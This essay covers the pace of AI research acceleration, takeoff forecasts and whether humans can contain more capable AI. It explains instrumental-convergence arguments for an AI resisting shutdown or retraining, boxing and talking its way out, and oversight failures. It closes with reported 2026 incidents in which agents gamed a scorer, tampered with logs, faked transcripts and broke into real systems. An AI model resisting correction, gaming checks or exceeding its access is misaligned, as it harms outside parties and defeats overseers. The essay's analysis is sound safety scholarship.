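Even an accurate measure of how much faster people write code would exaggerate the effect on research. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows why. If a share p of some work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

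Suppose a research project takes 100 hours. Researchers spend 40 of them writing code and the other 60 choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and working out what the results mean. If AI takes over nearly all the coding and cuts it from 40 hours to 4, the whole project takes 64 hours, so research is only 1.56 times as fast. If people need another 10 hours to check the AI's code, the project takes 74 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.35 times. Even if the AI wrote perfect code instantly, the other 60 hours would remain, limiting the speed-up to 1.67 times.

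At Anthropic, engineers now produce so much code that reviewing it has become a bottleneck, and staff have far more ideas than they can pursue. An automated reviewer helps check the code, but when Anthropic ran it on past code, it would have caught only about a third of the bugs that caused earlier failures of the company's website.

The eightfold rise in code is consistent with this. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what it implies for productivity, although some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If coding once took half of researchers' time, and each result still requires as much of the other work, then even instant coding could at most double the amount of code that people put to use. Much of an eightfold increase would then have to be code that contributes little to the results.

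Some of the extra code is useful work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. No engineer would have spent that long on it, so the fixes didn't save Anthropic four years of an engineer's time.

How much faster AI progresses when researchers become more productive is just as uncertain. Anthropic estimated that progress would double only if productivity gains were about ten times larger than those it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. By its estimate, if "productivity" means how fast each researcher can work, progress would double when researchers worked about five times as fast. A true fourfold gain would then already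 be having a large effect, which is one reason the paper gives for doubting that the gain was really fourfold.

### Has progress itself sped up?

A more direct approach is to measure whether new models are improving faster than they used to. METR did this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study ran for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, and drew on Anthropic's unpublished data and interviews with staff. It found that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's internal capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as about two years of progress in one.

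METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly to people using it as a research assistant rather than to AI working alone. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the result concerns "well specified tasks", so progress on vaguer work could have been slower.

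Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR's much lower figure of 1.9 has a different starting point, because it compares recent progress with a period when AI was already helping. Even if both had the same starting point, Amdahl's law could explain the gap. If half of the work that determines the pace of progress became 12 times as fast and the other half didn't change, progress would be about 1.8 times as fast. The two figures are closer to what Redwood's author expected than to Anthropic's estimate that doubling progress would take about a 40-fold gain.

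Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but thought it hard to say by how much. The report is better evidence than a company's account of itself, because METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses and was free to publish its main conclusions, but it covers only one company and readers largely have to take it on trust.

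AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Anthropic's leading model could then manage only tasks of about four minutes, so AI systems doing research were hardly responsible. Epoch AI points instead to the rise of reasoning models and more use of reinforcement learning. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025. The doubling at Anthropic therefore came on top of most of that earlier acceleration.

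OpenAI's results look much less dramatic than Anthropic's. Its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's index, only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the trend since late 2024. Some of the contrast with Anthropic may come from the measurements, because the two companies' figures use different indexes and comparison periods. OpenAI had warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as its figures for code, experiments and agent use.

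In a statement quoted by Chan and colleagues, Google says its staff use AI in almost all work on code, technical design and research ideas, though to different degrees. This wide use may not speed up progress, because if ideas are getting harder to find, the extra help may only make up for that.

### Who has the ideas

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, people still chose the direction of the research. OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the researchers credited people with every idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers on initial training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

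These recollections come from a few people, who may misremember who thought of what in a long conversation. But they are consistent with records of what agents did. OpenAI found in September that high-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of its coding agents' output.

Anthropic argues that AI's weakness at choosing research directions matters less than it seems, because great ideas are rare and most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up research a good deal without setting its direction. But people would still have to do that, and under Amdahl's law the time they took would limit the overall speed.

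In October 2026 the research organisation RAND reviewed public information and found that no disclosed system set its own research agenda or designed its own successors (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, 2026). It also found that the leading companies did not systematically report how much research AI does or how many improvements come from its ideas. The finding about disclosed systems may not cover the models behind the acceleration at Anthropic, which the company had not released. METR saw evidence about those models and concluded that people still controlled the research, with some signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

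## How fast do forecasters expect takeoff to be?

Forecasts of how long takeoff would last range from days to decades. The usual terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, he calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. A slow takeoff would give governments time to pass laws, see how they worked and improve them, while in a fast one people would have to rely on precautions they had already taken.

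The terms have changed meaning since then. Most of the forecasts below are for a takeoff lasting months or years, which Bostrom would have called moderate. Today, people who debate "slow" versus "fast" takeoff usually disagree about whether it would take several years or less than one.

### One project or the whole economy

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether a single AI project could leap ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson opened by describing an imaginary company called UberTool, which planned to build tools that improved one another, keep them to itself and grow until it dominated the economy. He asked whether anyone should invest in it.

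Hanson was doubtful because most useful innovations are small, come from many places and spread through trade and imitation. A company that cut itself off would therefore struggle to outgrow everyone else put together. Yudkowsky thought AI would be an exception. A company with better tools still relies on the same human brains, but an AI that could rewrite itself would be improving its own ability to make improvements. A small team with a slight lead might become unbeatable before its rivals could copy anything.

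Hanson also expected fast change, but he thought the whole economy would speed up together, which would leave power spread among many companies and countries. If Yudkowsky was right, the future could depend on the intentions and competence of one team.

### Christiano's test

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, proposed a way to distinguish slow takeoff from fast using economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years would take growth of about 19% a year.

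Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. Before anyone builds AI powerful enough to double the economy in a year, someone should have built AI that can make it grow by, say, 50%. He thought the weaker AI would probably come years earlier. He was far from certain, and later put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own test, at about 30%.

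Humans are the usual counterexample. Our brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet only we have built cities. Christiano answers that evolution did not select for the ability to build cities, so there was no reason for the halfway versions to appear first. AI companies, by contrast, are always trying to make useful AI, and they sell each version as soon as it is good enough. Yudkowsky replies with his chain reaction analogy, in which Fermi's physicists also added to their pile bit by bit, but its behaviour changed completely once k passed 1.

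A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would still be extremely fast. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers an economy in which AI can do any work that people do, and AI output triples every year. With human output fixed at 100, growth would look like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
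| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. Total output doubles again in the fifth year, so this case is roughly at the boundary of a slow takeoff. At the end of year 2, the economy would only be doing unusually well, but three years later it would be 3.6 times as large. If AI output quadrupled every year, total output would rise by only half in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast.

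Christiano stressed that a slow takeoff means AI changes the world sooner, because powerful but imperfect systems have large effects before superintelligence arrives. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues that gradual change would let people test systems slightly below human level and win government support, though no one actor would have much control over the result. A sudden takeoff would give them little warning.

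World output also may not show whether humans are losing control of AI, which is what people most want to know. An AI system could get beyond anyone's control while it was still inside one company's data centres, before it had added much to the economy. The takeoff might then count as slow by Christiano's test, or never register on it, even though any warning from economic growth would come too late to prevent the loss of control.

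### Calculating a takeoff

In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to estimate in advance how fast takeoff would be, which economic statistics can show only afterward. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could do all of them. He asked how much more "effective compute" the second kind of AI would need than the first. Effective compute combines hardware with algorithms, so doubling both the amount of compute and the efficiency of the algorithms quadruples it. Takeoff is shorter if the gap in effective compute is smaller or if companies, with AI's help, can cross it faster.

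That framework covered chips, spending and software, and it included the period when AI does only part of the research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, took a narrower question. They start at the moment when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The company gets no more chips after that. What happens next depends mainly on three quantities:

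- **Initial speed-up.** Software progress becomes 2 to 32 times faster than it was between 2020 and 2024, with a central estimate of 8.
- **Returns to research effort (r).** The range is 0.4 to 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2.
- **Distance to the ceiling.** Software can improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten. That is about 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace, since effective compute has been growing roughly tenfold a year.

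Davidson and Houlden ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which means that a computer drew a value at random from each range, worked out the resulting takeoff and repeated this many times. They gave each doubling within a range the same chance, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 was as likely as one between 16 and 32. In each run, r fell steadily as software improved and reached zero at the ceiling. The share of runs in which a given amount of progress fitted into a given time is their estimate of its probability:

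| Progress, at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

The field went from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT in three years, and from ChatGPT to OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in another three. A similar jump from AI systems that match expert researchers would produce AI well above human level in many fields.

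These results depend heavily on the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of recent progress and chips the other half. With no new chips, software has to improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one. An eightfold jump would be enough even if the pace never rose again. Delivering ten years of progress in one requires software to improve 20 times as fast on average, so the loop usually has to keep accelerating and the ceiling has to be far away. If r starts at 1.2, the loop accelerates only for the first sixth of the distance to the ceiling.

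The eightfold figure is a cautious choice among several estimates. When asked directly, five AI researchers predicted, on average, a tenfold speed-up in software. When they considered each source of the speed-up separately, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up. A simple growth model gave 15-fold. On these estimates, 900 times the labour makes progress only 8 to 28 times faster, mostly because experiments still need compute.

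The estimate of r is shakier. Davidson and Houlden start with 1.4, a measurement from computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because better training also produces cleverer systems, and raise it to about 4 to account for improvements made after initial training. They then cut it to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer make the easy discoveries that each larger scale of hardware brings, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen with time. Each step is a judgment call. The doubling, for instance, draws on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without the doubling, r would be about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start.

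Davidson and Houlden say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. The 60% also assumes that AI has already automated all of the research and that nobody pauses to understand or check the results, so it isn't the overall probability of an intelligence explosion. Some economists who work on AI, such as Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, are more doubtful even under those assumptions. They are sceptical that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

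### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story of a faster takeoff. In 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, fully automates its coding and then builds superintelligence. The story has two endings, one in which people slow down and one in which they race on. Davidson and Houlden roughly calculated that their own model gave about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the central forecast behind the scenario.

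The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later because they thought the date could be much later but not much earlier. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says he and his co-writers wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, but it also gives people something to check.

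Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which would move the takeoff to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the figure at 70–90% by August 2026, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

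The scenario correctly predicted that early 2026 would be about automating code. It put the best Chinese models about six months behind the American leader, while the update put the gap at about four months. It wrongly predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and that leading companies would have better security than they did. It also predicted that AI would become a much bigger public concern, but the survey the group had chosen to measure this showed no change. The group counts that as its largest error.

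Their forecasts have moved in both directions since the scenario came out. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than their old model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed the dates little but forecast a somewhat slower takeoff, because the model now included the time needed to retrain an AI system with each new set of algorithms.

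The largest change in forecasts came from METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was responsible for a 1.7-fold speed-up. On this measure, progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, though most other measures had been behind it in August. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, all the forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given even odds of reaching it before 2029. The forecasters also put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

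They reached the new date using several methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains that staff reported gave mid-2028. A third method, which kept only the runs of their model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, gave February 2027.

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on the same METR report and on figures from Anthropic. The third method also depends on a few unlikely runs of the August model, which underestimated the speed-up. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, that model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November, and the group could not say with confidence why its forecast was too low.

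METR thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. METR also said that it was not confident in its conclusion that no bottleneck would stop progress over the next 12 months, and that its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

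Still, others were surprised in the same direction. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

### What other people expect

People who don't specialise in takeoff have tended to give lower odds. For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records on general forecasting questions, estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, defined as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%.

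The groups then made forecasts on the assumption that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the survey thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

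These answers are closer to Davidson and Houlden's 60% than they seem, because the survey's main question included the chance that AI would not automate the research in time. The survey also asked about two years of rapid progress rather than one. Both groups were very small, and METR warns that the experts were not representative of the field.

Superforecasters and experts disagreed far more about what acceleration would do to the world. The survey asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for each event, while the experts' was above 18%. A gap remained even when forecasters assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The superforecasters explained their low estimates by citing physical and technical barriers and human intervention.

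A larger panel was also cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. But the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics.

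Interviews explain the reasons behind forecasts better than surveys do. Field and colleagues found that researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Fifteen of the 25 researchers distinguished carrying out research from choosing what to research, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. Two of them thought that AI would easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

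The researchers also suggested reasons why the two groups disagreed. Staff at the companies said they had repeatedly seen confident objections turn out to be wrong. Some academics said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join the companies, and the companies want to impress investors. Any of these could cause the disagreement, whichever side was right. The interviews took place before most of the speed-up that METR measured, and they are a better guide to the arguments than to how many researchers hold each view.

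Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the best-known forecast from inside a company when he told Axios there was a better than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. He means that a person could tell the system to make a better version of itself, and it would do so with no further help. This is one person's judgment, and his company is trying to build such systems. The forecast also covers only when AI will start to improve itself this way, and the gains could still shrink afterward.

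### Predictions that events can check

Christiano's claim that slightly worse versions come first has held up well so far. AI wrote small pieces of code before it could complete whole tasks, and it is speeding up research before it can take over that work. According to the Hindustan Times, large models can already build smaller ones alone, and can build other large ones with human help. In one case, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team, left an agent to speed up the training of a small chatbot. Within a week, the agent had cut the training time from just over two hours to 1 hour 39 minutes, using improvements that Karpathy called unoriginal but had missed himself.

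This is evidence against the idea that powerful AI would arrive almost without precedent. A sudden jump could still come later, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could look much like this until it crossed the threshold.

Hanson's expectation that no project would get far ahead has also held so far, judging by the four-month gap between the best American and Chinese models. But that estimate may understate the leader's advantage, and the leading companies have unreleased models stronger than their public ones. If Anthropic is speeding up much more than OpenAI, as their figures suggest, and keeps doing so, it could pull away over a few years without any sudden leap. The two companies measure progress differently, so it is too early to say whether Anthropic is speeding up more.

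Christiano's economic prediction is still open, because world output is not yet growing at close to 19% a year. It could become hard to meet if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027. If world output doubled in 2029, for example, it would have to have grown by more than a third in each of 2027 and 2028 for the takeoff to count as slow.

People who expect the loop to fade, such as Naam, predict that progress would slow if companies stopped adding chips and staff. Nobody can test this yet because no leading company has stopped. If the speed-up held steady at about 1.7 times through 2027, that would fit their view better than the AI Futures Project's forecast, which requires AI's contribution to keep growing.

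METR's survey question will also be settled soon. The two-year period it asks about must end before 2029, so unless the threefold pace has already begun, progress would have to average that pace across almost all of 2027 and 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher can be tested even earlier, at the end of 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown before then.

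## Can people set limits that a more capable AI would stay within?

An AI that outperformed every team of human researchers by the end of 2027 would settle much of the argument about speed, but people might still control it. Good's optimism depended on the ultraintelligent machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and he found it curious that people so seldom raised this point outside science fiction.

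His condition is difficult to use as a safeguard because people would be asking the machine how to control it, and they would have to trust its advice before they had any control. A machine that only seemed docile could give bad advice that sounded as good as the honest advice of a docile one.

Some people go further than Good and believe that a superior mind would escape any framework that lesser minds could build. The AI would have to be able to escape, and it would also have to try. An adult in a child's playpen could climb out at any time but might have no reason to.

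### Why a machine might resist an off switch

A machine might resist being turned off even if nobody had given it a wish to survive. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) warned that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist attempts to turn it off, copy itself onto other machines and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that because a robot can't play chess while it is off, one whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on.

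The same robot would have a use for almost anything. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) points out that it would play better chess with more computing power and with money for books and tutors. Copies of the robot in different places would make losing any one of them less serious.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned these examples into a general argument. He began by claiming that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might care about nothing except calculating the digits of pi. He then argued that very different goals would lead to similar behaviour:

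1. A system has a goal that extends into the future.
2. It will usually have a better chance of achieving that goal if it still exists, still has the same goal, and has more knowledge and resources.
3. A sufficiently intelligent system will recognise this.
4. It therefore has a reason to protect itself and its goal and to gather resources, whatever the goal is.

Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because many different goals lead to the same means. Even a modest goal may not limit how many resources a system uses. A machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips can always use more resources to recheck the count. Bostrom's pi machine would cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced the most digits, then turn on them if it expected to produce more without them. Its good behaviour while it was weak would therefore be poor evidence of what it would do once it was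 powerful.

Bostrom thought keeping a goal could matter more to software than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little when people delete one copy if another keeps pursuing the same goal. Retraining would be a bigger threat because it could change the goal in every copy.

He also listed exceptions. A system might change its goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. It might not learn something if it could ask a reliable expert instead, and rivals could make gathering resources not worthwhile. He disliked Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an urge. People fill in tax returns to avoid trouble, without any urge to do so.

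The argument's weak point is that a system can have a reason to do something and still not do it. A robot that cared only about its current game would have little to gain from buying computers. It is also unclear whether today's models have the kind of single lasting goal the argument depends on, since developers train them on human writing and then on many different tasks. The argument is strongest for a system that pursues one far-reaching goal and gives no weight to anything else.

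Greater intelligence might also bring better goals, a possibility Chalmers traced to Immanuel Kant's view that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, an intelligence explosion could produce a "morality explosion" too. Chalmers leaned towards David Hume's opposing view that reason can serve any desire, but he wasn't certain. Bostrom replied that a machine might be superb at planning and still lack whatever makes moral truths persuasive.

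### A box that nothing leaks out of

The obvious precaution against an AI that might try to escape is to seal it in. Chalmers examined the most thorough version of this idea, which he called the "leakproof singularity". People would create AI inside a simulated world, let it develop there, perhaps through many generations, and watch it until they were satisfied that it was safe.

He concluded that a perfect seal was impossible, or at least pointless. An AI would be useless to people who couldn't observe it, and anything they observed could influence them. The observers would also have the power to let it out. An AI that could talk to them might describe the diseases it would cure if they gave it more access, and a superintelligence that understood human psychology would know which appeal was likely to work. Even an AI that never spoke could choose its behavior to influence the people watching,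 if it had learned enough about them from human texts. Its builders would therefore have to keep information from getting in as well as out, and the design of the simulated world might still contain clues about them.

AI companies have not tried to seal their systems in this way. Their models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and customers want them to use the internet. There is little evidence, however, that an AI could talk its way out. In 2002 Yudkowsky played a confined AI in conversations with volunteers and reported that he had persuaded some of them to release him. He kept the conversations secret, and the volunteers knew that nothing bad would happen if they gave in.

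Chalmers still thought that confinement was worth using with early systems. People could study an AI at or slightly above human level before giving it more freedom, and slow the simulation down if they needed more time. The simulation's hardware would also limit how far any intelligence explosion inside it could go. A barrier that could not contain a superintelligence might contain its predecessors long enough for people to find faults in them. That would help only if the faults were visible at that stage and people could recognise them.

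### Checking work that nobody understands

Faults get harder to spot as AI does more of the research and people lose the skills to check it. Chan and colleagues add that recent generations of AI have been harder to oversee, and that nobody has found a reliable way to use AI for oversight. Some people who build these systems already feel out of touch with their own work. An employee quoted by Anthropic described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

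People can sometimes check work they couldn't have done themselves. A simple program can verify every step of a mathematical proof that no person can follow, and a stopwatch can show whether new code runs faster. It is much harder to check whether a research plan is wise, or how a new model will behave in an untested situation. A company could ask one AI to judge another, but it would then have to trust the AI doing the judging. If both systems were trained in similar ways, they might miss the same problems.

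A fault that people missed could also spread from one AI system to the next, because AI systems increasingly produce the training data and code for their successors and help to test them. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the next generation. Without any ill intent, a system with poor judgement about safety might write poor safety tests. Chalmers worried that even well-meaning systems might fail to pass on their values, for instance if an emergency forced one to build a more powerful successor before it could get the successor's values right.

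Small risks add up over many generations of AI. A hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations of 10% gains. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing on the right values, and nobody ever repaired a failure, the chance that all 49 would succeed would be about 61%. At 95% per generation, it would be about 8%.

The assumption that nobody repairs any faults is probably too pessimistic. Later systems might be better at finding faults, including those in their own training, and people could stop after each generation to look for them. But the faults that remain after many generations would tend to be those that the checks cannot detect.

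### What the halting problem rules out

It would help to have a test that could correctly classify any AI system as safe or unsafe. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that no such test can exist. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of working out whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can solve it for every program.

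*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains Turing's result with a story about a librarian. The librarian compiles a catalogue that predicts, for every book, whether its author will write a sequel. One author decides to look up the prediction for his own book and do the opposite, so whatever the librarian writes in that entry will be wrong. Similarly, a program could run a supposed halting test on itself and then do the opposite of what the test predicted.

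Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect safety test would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose that a test can take any program and correctly report whether running it would harm people.
2. Choose any program, T, that can't itself harm anyone. Write a second program that runs T and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The second program harms people only if T stops.
4. Testing the second program for harm would therefore reveal whether T stops. Since this would work for every T, the safety test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

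Some researchers assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and so conclude that nobody could calculate in general whether it would do harm.

The proof is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge point out in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that people rarely need to judge every possible program, only a specific one. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Likewise, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved. Engineers have even proved that an entire operating system works as intended.

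The result also does not rule out a very cautious test, one that approves only programs it can prove harmless. Such a test would never approve a harmful program. The theorem implies that it would also have to reject some harmless ones, which people might accept.

Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that formal proofs would work for a superintelligence. Such proofs suit programs with narrow jobs, such as scheduling trains, but a machine that could help end poverty or epidemics would have to deal with the whole world. CSER answers that even a very capable AI wouldn't have to run arbitrary programs, and that its builders could design it not to. Being able to follow any set of instructions with pencil and paper doesn't make people impossible to predict.

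Melo and colleagues describe one way to guarantee that an AI system never produces an unacceptable output. A separate program, the judge, examines each output of an AI model and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The guarantee holds if the model always finishes running and the judge is correct. This is more practical than testing every input in advance, since a 300-bit input, about 38 characters of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

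The judge would be difficult to write because somebody would have to define harm precisely enough for a program to detect it, including harm that comes from a long series of steps that each look acceptable. An agent that works in a continuous loop might also never produce a final answer to judge, so Melo and colleagues want AI systems that always stop.

Approximate tests also remain possible, and Alfonseca and colleagues accept that their error rate could be very small, though never zero. Whether such a test is good enough depends on how often the system acts. If each action had a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful and undetected, a system that took a million actions would have about a 63% chance of doing harm at least once.

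The theorem applies to programs in general, regardless of their intelligence. That includes spreadsheets, which people use without worrying about losing control of them. Whether an AI would stay within its limits depends on how that particular AI behaves, and people got some evidence about this in 2026.

### The incidents of 2026

The largest incident was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research jointly found for the week of 7–13 July. Within four hours, the agents found a way of cheating that worked throughout their hacking test. They then spent days working together to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with the logs.

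The roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. They also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were fake, which is worrying because people rely on transcripts to learn what agents have done. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join in.

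Anthropic's incidents were smaller. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records. On 30 July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which Claude models had got into real organisations' computers during tests. In September Anthropic added a fourth, from January. By then it had scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

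In all four cases, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude therefore didn't break out of a sealed environment. In each run, a single copy of Claude worked for between 10 and 34 hours.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software on a public site and entered a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation |
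| An unreleased research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated outsiders | Believed it was in a copy of the internet, and stopped when it realised it wasn't |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it failed to abandon its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

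Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. It later decided it had trusted that reasoning too much. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when researchers showed them the same evidence without the rest of the task. When the researchers reran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 admitted that it might do real harm but usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

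Anthropic found that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and were willing to do harm to finish a task. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the task, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would still have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor, like the model, concluded that the setting was simulated. Other safeguards would have caught the case, but Anthropic had turned off its usual cyber protections for the tests.

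According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in a separate test for which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. A faulty connection therefore does not excuse those actions.

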